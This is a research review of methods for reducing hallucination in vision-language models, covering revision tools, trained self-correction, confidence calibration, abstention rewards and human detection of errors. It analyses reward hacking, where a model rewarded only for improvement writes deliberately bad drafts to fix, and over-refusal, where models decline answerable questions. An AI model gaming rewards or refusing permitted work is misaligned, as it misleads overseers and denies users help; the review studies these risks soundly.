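Mao and colleagues also ran Woodpecker on the newer models, keeping its original visual tools. It lowered InternVL3.5's score on MME-Hallucination from 743 to 715, and almost half of the loss came from questions about position. Tools that could correct LLaVA's answers in 2023 can therefore introduce errors into a better model's answers.

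### Separating the tool from the revision

The ablation on POPE's 9,000 COCO questions shows how much each part of Kestrel contributes:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL alone | 87.37% |
| Repeated revision only | 87.44% |
| Grounding tool only | 87.50% |
| Kestrel without the tool or its written evidence | 87.58% |
| Kestrel without repeated revision | 89.16% |
| Kestrel without the rule for changing answers | 89.30% |
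| Full Kestrel | 89.45% |

Repeated revision and the tool each add only about 0.1 points on their own, while the full system adds 2.1. The tool and the process that turns its output into usable evidence each achieve little without the other. A version with both but without repeated revision still gains 1.8 of the 2.1 points. This agrees with the worked example, in which a second round can't help much unless it brings in something new.

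The rule against over-correction adds 0.15 points, or about 14 answers out of 9,000. It might matter more for long descriptions, which contain many true statements that over-correction could remove. Both benchmarks use yes-or-no questions, so the results don't show how well Kestrel would revise a full description of an image.

### Re-examining neglected parts of the image

Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, published in December, looked for new evidence without an outside detector. Their method first estimates how uncertain the model is, using a weighted average of four signals:

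- how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words
- how widely its attention is scattered across the image
- how much its answer changes when it answers several times
- how many hedging words it uses, such as "possibly"

If the score for a claim is above 0.3, the method finds and enlarges parts of the image that received little attention while the model wrote that claim. It then checks the claim with a specific question, such as "Is there a microwave visible in this region?" If the answer clearly contradicts the claim, the method removes or changes the claim. If the answer is unclear, it adds a word such as "possibly". The process runs for up to three rounds and stops when uncertainty is low or no longer changing.

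A second look at an enlarged crop can reveal details that the encoder lost at the original size. The uncertainty score is harder to justify, because the paper doesn't explain how it puts the four signals on the same scale. Hedging words also raise the score, so a confident hallucination looks safer on that measure than a cautious true statement.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on adversarial POPE rose from 75.9% to 80.6%, and 2.8 of the 4.7 points came from the first round. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 38.5% to 28.7%, a drop of about nine answers out of 96.

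Part of the POPE gain came from the model saying "yes" less often. The reported accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that the model wrongly said "yes" to about 26% of questions about absent objects, down from about 42%. They also imply that it recognised fewer of the objects that were present, about 87% compared with 94% before. These are estimates, and the paper's F1 score for the original model doesn't quite fit them, but they suggest some over-correction.

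Accuracy was 77.2% when the researchers chose what to re-examine at random. They conclude that revision without guidance is ineffective, but it scored 1.3 points higher than no revision. Using the image only at its original size gave 78.1%, so enlargement accounts for roughly half of the total gain.

The method fails when attention is a poor guide to which regions to crop. If attention is concentrated on a large object in the centre, the crops may miss a small object at the edge. If the kettle is outside the enlarged region, the model may correctly reply that it can't see one there, and the revision could then delete the true claim that the picture contains a kettle.

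Enlargement doesn't help much when the model sees the right details but interprets them wrongly, such as mistaking walking for running. Sanogo and Ardiccioni report a gain of 5.4 points for relations, compared with 12.2 for attributes. They tested only one model, so the thresholds may need changing for others.

They say ordinary double-checking fails because models defend their first answers. But the work they cite for this is about whether models' explanations help people predict the models' behaviour, not about double-checking. Models also repeat most of their errors when they can't see the first answer, which suggests a different main cause.

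### The cost of each answer

Even a simple double-check needs one extra call to the model to judge the answer, and another if the model has to answer again. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary self-verification produced about 2.5 answers per question, with a limit of three. With one check per answer, that is around five calls instead of one. MirageCheck adds roughly four more calls whenever the first check accepts an answer.

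Kestrel took 18.75 seconds per question on an A100 processor, 24 times as long as Qwen3-VL alone (0.78 seconds), and its peak memory use was 23% higher. Stopping after one round cut the time by about a third, to 12 seconds, and gave 89.28% accuracy on POPE, only 0.17 points below the full system.

Sanogo and Ardiccioni give inconsistent figures for how much computation their method needs. They estimate eight times as much as a normal answer in one place and five times in another, but in their timings the method took about 8 seconds and a normal answer about 3, which is less than three times as long. The eightfold estimate assumes two rounds, although the experiments allowed three.

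## Training models to correct their own answers

Asking a model to check its own answer often fails because the model misreads the image the same way twice. Developers can instead train it to revise, using examples that pair a flawed draft with a better answer. These examples contain the errors the model should avoid, so the training has to treat the draft differently from the correction. If training made every word of "There is a microwave on the counter. Wait, there isn't one" more probable, the model would learn to make the mistake as well as correct it.

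### Feedback, revision and a choice

*Volcano* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023), an early example, trained a single model based on LLaVA-1.5 to answer a question, write feedback on its answer, revise the answer and choose between the two versions.

Volcano's training examples began with draft answers from an older LLaVA model. GPT-3.5, which couldn't process images, received each draft with a reference answer, captions and a list of objects, and wrote feedback such as "The picture shows no microwave". Volcano learned to write this feedback from the image, the question and the draft, and to write the reference answer when also given the feedback. The draft was only an input, so the training didn't teach Volcano to write it. One weakness is that GPT-3.5 had the reference answer when it wrote the feedback, whereas Volcano has to find the error without it.

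In use, Volcano revises its best answer so far, then compares the old and new versions in random order. It stops when it prefers the old one, or after three rounds. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on MMHal-Bench:

| Version | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.42 | 55% |
| Volcano's first answer | 2.45 | 52% |
| Revision accepted without a choice | 2.33 | 56% |
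| One round with a choice | 2.54 | 51% |
| Up to three rounds with a choice | 2.60 | 49% |

Half of the reduction in hallucination appeared in the first answer, before any revision. Accepting every revision was worse than not revising at all, so the final choice between the original and revised answers matters. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones more easily than it can write a right one. But the whole improvement on this small test is about six answers and could be due to chance. Accuracy on POPE's 9,000 questions rose from 86.1% to 88.2%, which is better evidence that Volcano helps, but not that revising the answers helps.

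The researchers also trained LLaVA-RLHF's starting model on their data. The resulting model had a hallucination rate of 59%, against 68% for LLaVA-RLHF, and they conclude that models learn more from written feedback than from a numerical reward. The comparison is uneven because Volcano can generate up to ten pieces of text per question (a draft and three rounds of three steps), while LLaVA-RLHF answers once.

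### Marking doubtful phrases and backing up

Volcano finishes an answer before checking it. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) trained models to check each phrase as they write it. The method, REVERSE, adds three special tokens to the vocabulary. One marks the start of a phrase, another marks the end of a phrase that the image supports, and the third marks the end of a doubtful phrase.

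The researchers marked the noun phrases in LLaVA-1.5's training answers as supported. They then used simple rules and GPT-4o-mini to make false versions, which end as soon as the false phrase does. The resulting dataset has 6.8 million pairs of questions and answers, about 2.9 million of them false. Training minimises this loss:

L = −Σ wᵢ log P(yᵢ | image, question, earlier tokens)

The weight wᵢ is 0 for words inside a false phrase and 1 for everything else. In "A red kettle sits beside a microwave", the model learns to put the doubt marker after "microwave" but gets no training to write "microwave".

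When the model writes an answer, a program monitors the markers:

1. At the end of each phrase, the program reads the probability of the doubt marker. If it is below a threshold, τ, the model continues.
2. If it is above τ, the program deletes the text back to the last supported phrase. The model tries again with more randomness, up to ten times.
3. If that fails, the program goes back to the last punctuation mark, in case the problem began earlier. It can also add a hint to the prompt that lists the suspicious phrases.
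4. After 50 failed attempts, the program returns the text with a warning.

For LLaVA models, τ is 0.003. The threshold is so low because the doubt marker rarely gets a high probability, even after a hallucination. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER's free descriptions:

| Version | Descriptions with a false object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| REVERSE training without resampling | 36.3% | 53.2% |
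| REVERSE with τ = 0.003 | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| REVERSE with τ = 0.0003 | 10.2% | 26.9% |

Unlike Volcano, REVERSE gets almost all of its reduction in hallucination from revising. At the standard threshold, the reduction is modest, but coverage does not fall. The stricter threshold removes most false objects, but also about half of the real ones. That loss of coverage is large by the standards of preference training. Han and colleagues' method reached almost the same hallucination rate on this base model with little loss of coverage, and it needs no resampling. With REVERSE, however, a user can change the threshold without retraining the model.

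The low threshold also causes many false alarms. The program intervened in 63% of the AMBER descriptions, although only about 36% contained a false object. So at least two in five of its interventions were in descriptions without one, though some of these may have had wrong colours or positions, which AMBER doesn't count here.

On open-ended questions, REVERSE mainly made the model better at declining to answer. The HaloQuest test includes questions with false premises, questions the image can't answer and visually difficult questions. With the strict threshold, accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 10.7% to 58.8%, but accuracy on the visually difficult ones fell from 39.5% to 18.7%. When the model returned an empty answer, as it often did, Wu and colleagues prompted it to point out the false premise or the missing information. Because that prompt suits this test well, it probably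 accounts for part of the gain. Yes-or-no answers leave little to resample, and the score on POPE, which uses such questions, stayed at 85.9.

### Rewriting any earlier word

A left-to-right model can't change an early word without discarding what follows it, so a false word keeps influencing the rest of the description.

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills in those it is most confident about, often several at a time. Each position can use the text on both sides, so the model could in principle revise any word at any step. In practice, most of these models never change a word after filling it in, so early errors still lead to later ones. Filling several positions at once also produces repeated words and broken grammar.

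Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Denoising to Refining*, trained a diffusion model called ReDiff to rewrite. At every step, it fills in some blanks and predicts all the earlier words again. In one example, it changed "a tall green plant" to "a small green plant" near the end of writing. Its training has two stages:

- **Planted errors:** The researchers took 260,000 pairs of images and captions, replaced about a tenth of the words at random and added false details from the ViCrit dataset. The model learned to restore the original caption. The loss also covers undamaged words, so the model learns to leave correct text alone.
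- **Its own errors:** The model wrote about 10,000 drafts, and OpenAI's o4-mini corrected them with the help of the image and a reference caption. The loss covers only the passages that o4-mini changed. Anything it left alone might still be false, and training on that text would reinforce the error.

ReDiff starts from LLaDA-V, an existing diffusion model. The scores below come from CapMAS, a test of detailed captions in which GPT-4o judges how accurate and how complete they are:

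| Model | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | 61.1 | 49.2 |
| LLaDA-V with ordinary training on the same data | 59.7 | 54.2 |
| Planted errors only | 58.0 | 51.7 |
| Own errors only | 59.5 | 53.4 |
| ReDiff (both stages) | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (left-to-right) | 82.7 | 57.3 |

Most of the gain in coverage came from the extra data, since ordinary training produced it too. Learning to rewrite added 3.6 points of factuality over ordinary training, but only with both stages. Either stage alone left the model less accurate than LLaDA-V. A second round of correcting its own drafts lowered the model's factuality slightly, to 62.2.

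ReDiff's clearest benefit is readable text at high speed. When the models filled in eight positions at a time, ReDiff scored 67.4 for overall caption quality, against 46.4 for ordinary training. The model with ordinary training scored higher on factuality (67.8 against 65.1), probably because its garbled captions contained fewer claims to check, so the factuality scores are misleading at that speed.

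Qwen2.5-VL can't change a word once it has generated it, yet it scores 19 points higher than ReDiff on factuality. This suggests that error cascades are only a small part of the reason diffusion models hallucinate more. However, the two models also differ in their training data and much else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they generate text.

### Why rewarding improvement can backfire

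Reinforcement learning offers another way to teach revision, which is to let the model answer twice and reward it for doing better the second time. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer | Reward for improvement | Reward for both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 1 |
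| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only improvement earns a reward, the best strategy is to write a bad draft and then repair it. A model could invent a microwave just to remove it. Rewarding only the second answer doesn't encourage this, but it doesn't discourage it either. One solution is to reward both answers and add a small bonus for improvement:

R = R₁ + R₂ + b(R₂ − R₁)

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the two answers, and b is the size of the bonus. Two right answers earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + b. As long as b is below 1, the model earns more by getting the first answer right.

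*Sherlock* teaches revision with preference training, so it doesn't use a reward of this kind, but its losses deal with the same problem. The base model is Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion parameters. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on this loss:

L = −[log π(good | x) + log π(good | x, bad, t)]

Here x is the image and question, "good" and "bad" are two reasoning chains with their answers, and t is an instruction to correct the previous attempt. The first term trains the model to write the good answer straight away, and the second trains it to write the good answer after seeing the bad one.

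For the preference stage, the researchers cut a good reasoning chain at a random step, added noise to the image and had the model finish the chain. The new ending is usually worse. The model learns to replace the bad ending with the good one and to avoid the reverse. A separate DPO term favours good first answers. The drift penalty, β, is close to 0.5 when the cut comes near the start, where the two versions differ more, and about 0.17 when it comes at the end. The higher value makes the updates more cautious.

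The model then trains on its own revisions for two rounds, each with 5,000 unlabelled questions. It revises each answer three times, and if the three revisions reach the same conclusion, the last one becomes the preferred answer. Agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct, though, because the model tends to repeat its misreadings.

First-attempt accuracy is a simple way to check whether training has taught a model to write bad first drafts that it can then improve. In *Sherlock*, average first-attempt accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 62.2 after fine-tuning to 64.1 at the end of training, and Volcano's first answers didn't get worse. But neither method rewards improvement alone, so these results don't show how serious the problem would be in a method that does.

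### Better reasoning or a more faithful answer?

The eight benchmarks in *Sherlock* mostly test general knowledge, science and mathematics. Only HallusionBench tests hallucination.

| Version | Average of eight benchmarks | HallusionBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 58.7 | 42.7 | 49.7 |
| After training, first answer | 64.1 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| After training, three revisions | 65.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
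| After training, majority vote of eight answers | 65.1 | 49.3 | 54.0 |

Most of the improvement was again in the first answer. Revising added 1.3 points on average, while taking a majority vote instead added 1.0. Revision's lead over the vote was larger on HallusionBench, and it took half as long. Other reasoning models gained nothing from revising. The average for LLaVA-CoT, which uses the same base model and five times as much annotated data, fell from 63.2 to 63.0 after revision.

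The HallusionBench result shows that more final answers were right, but not necessarily that the model made fewer false statements about the image. The paper's main example asks whether the left circle in an optical illusion is smaller than the right one. The first attempt correctly says that the circles are the same size but then concludes "Yes", which the revision changes to "No". The model had already read the image correctly, so it corrected its reasoning. The main results don't count false claims in the reasoning chains, and the tests don't include free-form descriptions, so there is no direct evidence that revision made the text more faithful to the image.

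Critiques from other models didn't help with hallucination either. Critiques from Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the trained model's average score from 64.1 to 64.9 but left its HallusionBench score almost unchanged, at 48.6. Critiques from two weaker models lowered the average.

### The self-correction blind spot

Models can often correct other models' errors but miss the same kinds of error in their own answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discuss this "self-correction blind spot" in *ESC*, drawing on earlier research. Consistent with this, Jin and colleagues found that models working with medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

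The blind spot matters for training because a model trained to correct planted errors may not learn to detect its own. REVERSE uses only planted errors. In ReDiff, training on 10,000 of the model's own drafts, corrected by o4-mini, gave slightly better factuality than training on 260,000 captions with planted errors, although o4-mini's corrections may also have been better training material.

ESC (Emotional Self-Correction) tries to get around the blind spot without training. A separate verifier model judges the first answer. If the verifier rejects it, the program adds an emotional statement to the prompt and the original model answers again. The verifier then chooses between the two answers. Nguyen and colleagues believe that emotional language makes models reason more slowly and carefully, and they found that negative, low-energy emotions worked best.

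The evidence that this training reduces hallucination is weak. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points on the three versions of POPE and by 1.1 points on HallusionBench. Qwen2-VL-7B gained about 30 points on POPE, but its original score wasn't credible. Its original accuracy of 50.8% and F1 of 3.4 imply that it said "yes" for fewer than 2% of the objects that were present, so the evaluation was probably faulty. On HallusionBench, where its original score looks normal, it gained 0.6 points.

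The researchers compared emotional and neutral wording only on VLSafe, a test of harmful requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 71.6% of these requests originally, 48.6% when a neutral prompt asked it to review its answer, and 31.2% with ESC. Emotional wording helped there, but refusing a harmful request is a different skill from recognizing whether an object is in an image. POPE had no neutral comparison, so the small gains on it could come entirely from the verifier and the second attempt.

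In ESC, LLaVA-1.5-7B did worse on VLSafe when it verified its own answers than when any outside verifier did. This result also doesn't show that the blind spot is what limits self-checking, because LLaVA-1.5 is an old model and may be a poor judge of anyone's answers. Separating the two explanations would require having it judge other models' answers as well.

### Whether older methods fail on stronger models

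Fu (2026), in *Self-Correction Inside the Model*, claims that earlier remedies for hallucination work much less well on stronger models. Fu examined errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found no consistent sign of the patterns that many of these remedies target, such as overreliance on language priors. Fu also tested five methods that change how a model picks its words, without retraining it. These are their LLaVA-Bench scores:

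| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 87.0 | 98.8 |
| DoLA | 60.5 | 66.2 | 99.8 |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 60.6 | 88.7 | 106.7 |
| DeCo | 57.0 | 86.8 | 60.6 |
| VDD | 59.4 | 87.2 | 106.3 |
| DAMO | 57.7 | 87.4 | 102.8 |

DoLA made Qwen2.5-VL's results much worse, and the other methods made little difference. Four of the five methods also lowered its accuracy on university-level questions. But the methods hardly helped LLaVA-1.5 in these tests either, so the results don't show that the methods stopped working on newer models. On Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three models, Visual Contrastive Decoding and VDD raised the LLaVA-Bench score by more than seven points, though neither improved the score on a perception test.

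Fu reports no Qwen results for methods that retrain the model, and other studies' results on Qwen models are mixed. REVERSE lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with a false object by 6 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 1.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had much less training data. Han and colleagues' method also lost most of its effect on a Qwen model, but APASI still worked well on one.

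## Confidence and human detection of the errors that remain

None of these methods removes every hallucination, so users still have to decide which answers to trust. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about photographs and get five wrong. The first assigns 95% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 95% to 90 answers and 50% to the other ten, which include four of its five errors. Users of the second model can find those four errors by checking ten answers, but the first model's confidence scores don't help its users choose which answers to check.

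How easily people detect an error also depends on what kind it is. Most people looking at the kitchen photograph would notice that it has no microwave, but fewer would question a claim that the chairs are oak.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) trained models to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples taught the format. Where no known answer was available, the target confidence was based on how closely five sampled answers agreed. This is a weak standard because models often repeat their misreadings.

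The next stage used GRPO with eight sampled answers per question. The core of the reward is:

R = a − (c − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. Suppose the model is asked what colour a kettle is, and two of the eight answers correctly say "red". If every answer states a confidence of 0.9, the right ones receive a reward of 0.99 and the wrong ones −0.81, and the average penalty for poor confidence is 0.61. If every answer states 0.25, the right ones receive 0.44 and the wrong ones −0.06, and the average penalty falls to 0.19. No other shared value gives a lower penalty, so the reward pushes confidence towards the share of answers that are right.

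Ding and colleagues also add a bonus when the whole group's confidence matches its accuracy better than the previous group's did. As written, this bonus can't affect training, because every answer in the group receives it equally and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. They still report that removing the bonus made calibration worse, so their code may differ from the published formula.

If the model's confidence in its answer is below 0.5, it can enlarge the part of the image that received the most attention and answer again. If its confidence is still low, it replies "I am not sure." The model needed the second look for 14.2% of prompts, which added 16.5% to the average response time.

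The table gives results for InternVL3-8B. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers sorted by stated confidence, so zero is perfect.

| Version | POPE F1 | MMHal-Bench score | Calibration error (adversarial POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.2 | 3.65 | 0.175 |
| GRPO without the confidence reward | 90.9 | 4.59 | 0.272 |
| SAVOR without the second look | 90.5 | 4.62 | 0.085 |
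| SAVOR | 92.4 | 4.85 | 0.085 |

Without the second look, SAVOR was about as accurate as ordinary GRPO. The confidence reward seems to have improved calibration, while the second look improved accuracy.

However, some of the calibration figures don't fit the accuracy figures. An F1 of 89.2 on adversarial POPE means that the GRPO model got at most about 12% of answers wrong, so overconfidence alone can't produce a calibration error above 0.12. An error of 0.272 would require substantial underconfidence, yet the paper describes this model as overconfident. On HallusionBench, the paper gives SAVOR an accuracy of 68.7% and an error rate of 9.4% after excluding the least confident tenth of answers. Even if every excluded answer were wrong, the error rate among the rest would be about 24%. The two results can't both be right unless they cover different questions.

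### Other evidence on calibration

Results from a separate group support this kind of reward more firmly. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B with the same core reward, which comes from an earlier method called RLCR. Calibration error fell from 0.421 to 0.167 across 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and reasoning. Part of that drop came from accuracy rising from 51.6% to 70.4%, closer to the model's high confidence.

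Confidence also became a better guide to whether an answer was right. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.524 to 0.694, where 0.5 is no better than random.

One method has the model report separate confidences in its reading of the image and in its reasoning. It trains the visual confidence using how much the model's predictions change when 80% of the image is masked and how certain the model is of each word. This reduced calibration error to 0.098 and raised accuracy to 72.7%.

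They also removed the images from one mathematics benchmark, which should make a well-calibrated model much less confident:

| Model | Confidence with images | Confidence without images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| *VL-Calibration* | 0.834 | 0.218 |

With a single confidence score, the model still assigned fairly high confidence to answers about images it had never received. Supervising the visual confidence score separately largely fixed this, at least for missing images. Misread images are a harder case because the model does receive visual information.

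*VL-Calibration* gives the confidence penalty twice the weight of accuracy, which can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. Leaving aside the visual term, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.12 on average if it made an honest attempt and reported 30% confidence, but zero if it gave a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Accuracy rose during training, so there is no sign that the model learned to do this. *SAVOR* weights accuracy and the confidence penalty equally, which avoids the problem.

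Supervised calibration before reinforcement learning also seems sensible. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidences stay clustered around a few values during reinforcement learning, and that adding a supervised stage first improved all five methods it tested.

### Rewarding "I can't tell from the image"

A reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to decline, and *TruthRL* found that it quickly drove abstention in text models to nearly zero. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, instead give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right should then answer only if:

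p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

With the penalty λ set to 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ at 4, the threshold is 80%. In the experiments on logic puzzles, low penalties produced models that answered readily, and high penalties produced cautious ones.

SAVOR rewards the answer "I am not sure" when fewer than 40% of the answers in the sampled group are right, and penalizes it otherwise. This needs no labels for unanswerable questions, but it rewards the model for declining whatever it finds difficult. A small kettle that a person can plainly see could count as uncertain. Removing the abstention reward lowered the MMHal-Bench score from 4.85 to 4.35 and hardly changed POPE. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the model declined questions it could have answered.

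Other work suggests that prompting models to identify unanswerable questions can also make them reject many answerable ones. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested 11 models on photographs with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. When asked the questions directly, the three commercial models abstained on only 16.3% of the unanswerable ones. When asked whether each question was answerable, they identified 94.9% of the unanswerable ones but also rejected 31.6% of the answerable ones.

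That trade-off looks worse in ordinary use, where most questions probably have an answer. If five questions in 100 are unanswerable, a model with those rates would correctly decline about five and needlessly decline about 30.

Training can raise refusal rates without teaching a model to recognise missing evidence. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models and tested them on unanswerable questions from *MoHoBench* (2025). Refusal rates rose from 14–35% to 88–95%, but one model both refused and tried to answer in up to 31% of its replies.

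None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image. This is a weak test of needless refusal, because a model could pass it while declining every specific question. Accuracy on university-level questions didn't change measurably, which is somewhat more reassuring. By contrast, Ahmed and colleagues' fine-tuning left one model refusing up to a quarter of good images.

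Results from other approaches are mixed. *Dr. No* (2026) reports that rejecting uncertain answers helped mainly by making the model refuse more often, including on questions it could answer. On spatial questions with hidden objects, no model in *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) both caught more than 55% of the unanswerable cases and was right in more than 55% of its abstentions. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), however, reports that preference data built around a model's own knowledge turned errors into abstentions without losing what the model knew.

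Current frontier models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models that had tools for examining satellite images. On recognition questions that needed a map, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98.0% of the rest. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. Out of 100 runs, Astra would give about 41 right answers and one wrong one, and Sol about 72 right and 20 wrong. Astra is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of a right one.

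Some of Astra's abstentions were unnecessary. It declined to answer 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly every time. Across all the recognition questions, Astra mostly abstained without viewing an image, so its abstentions are weak evidence of whether the image contained the answer.

### Errors that people overlook

Confidence scores help only if users see and act on them. Otherwise users have to notice errors themselves. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 40 volunteers 15 seconds to look for false words in each of a set of short descriptions. Only 20% noticed that a description wrongly called a boat wooden, and the median response took 2.3 seconds.

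The researchers call a hallucination obvious if at least four of five people catch it. They call it elusive if no more than two do, or if three do and the median response takes over 12 seconds. These labels depend on the time limit, and people would probably find some elusive errors easily if they had a minute to look.

In November, Pang, Ye and colleagues used the same distinction in reinforcement learning (*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, 2026). Their dataset has 2,728 items, of which 1,114 involve obvious hallucinations and 715 involve elusive ones. Five people checked each source item, this time with a 20-second limit.

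The training builds on DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO. DAPO drops questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, since they provide no training signal in GRPO, and samples more questions until the batch is full. It also allows a token's probability to rise more than it can fall in a single update.

The new version, DAPO-V, adds a penalty:

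R = C − k · w · (1 − C), where w = 1 − the share of people who judged the item correctly

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k sets the strength of the penalty. If 20% of people judged an item correctly, w is 0.8. With k at its starting value of 0.5, a wrong answer earns −0.4 on that item and 0 on an item that everyone judged correctly. k rises when the weighted error rate exceeds a set budget and falls when the rate is below it. The researchers measure the rate before DAPO drops any groups, because it would otherwise leave out questions the model always gets wrong.

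After GRPO-style comparison within the group, the penalty is equivalent to giving the item 40% more weight in training. With only five people per item, one person's judgement changes w by 0.2, so the weights are rough. All wrong answers to the same question also lose the same amount, however easy each one is to spot. The reward therefore trains the model to be right about details that people miss, but doesn't directly train it to make its remaining errors more visible.

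### The human study

In the human study, three versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B described the same images. The researchers selected 100 sentences with hallucinations from each version. Without knowing which version had written each sentence, ten participants judged whether it matched its image. The accuracy columns come from the separate test questions.

| Training | Accuracy on obvious items | Accuracy on elusive items | Hallucinations people detected | Average time |
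|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.38% | 32.72% | 70.0% | 12.39 s |
| DAPO | 80.63% | 56.82% | 60.0% | 13.15 s |
| DAPO-V | 81.98% | 65.13% | 77.2% | 11.84 s |

DAPO made LLaVA-OneVision much more accurate, but people caught fewer of its remaining hallucinations. With DAPO-V, they caught more than before training. DAPO-V was also more accurate than DAPO on elusive items in two Qwen models, by 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points, but the detection results cover only LLaVA-OneVision.

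The study is small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. If each sentence counts as one observation, the margin of error for a difference between two versions is about 13 points. This estimate is cautious because several people judged each sentence, but it ignores differences between the ten participants. The 17.2-point gap between DAPO and DAPO-V is probably real. The fall from 70.0% to 60.0% and the rise from 70.0% to 77.2% could both be due to chance.

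The prompt also instructed the model to make "bold inferences" about unclear details, so the sentences may not resemble its ordinary errors. Participants saw only ten correct sentences for every 100 false ones, and the detection rates exclude the correct ones, so someone who called every sentence false would have scored 100%.

### Why the remaining errors may be harder to spot

Detection can fall even if training makes no individual error harder to notice. Suppose people catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of elusive ones, and training removes more of the obvious ones:

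| | Obvious errors | Elusive errors | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 63 of 90 (70%) | 27 |
| After training | 20 | 20 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 |

The detection rate falls by ten percentage points because the errors that were easy to spot are gone. Users are still better off because they miss 16 errors instead of 27.

The accuracy results suggest that something like this happened. DAPO removed about 58% of the model's errors on obvious items but only 36% of those on elusive ones. If the test set has the same mixture as the full dataset, obvious items accounted for about 52% of these errors before training, 41% after DAPO and 45% after DAPO-V. This shift could explain much of the fall in detection after DAPO, but not why detection was higher after DAPO-V than before training, when obvious errors made up a larger share. That increase may be due to chance,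 or the mixture may differ in free descriptions.

Pang, Ye and colleagues used different sentences for each version of the model, so they can't tell whether people catch fewer errors after training because the kinds of errors changed or because the model presents them differently. A better comparison would match errors about the same kind of detail, such as a wrong material or a wrong count, and test whether people still catch fewer of them after training. Counting the hallucinations people miss per description would also show whether accuracy-only training leaves users with more or fewer undetected errors.
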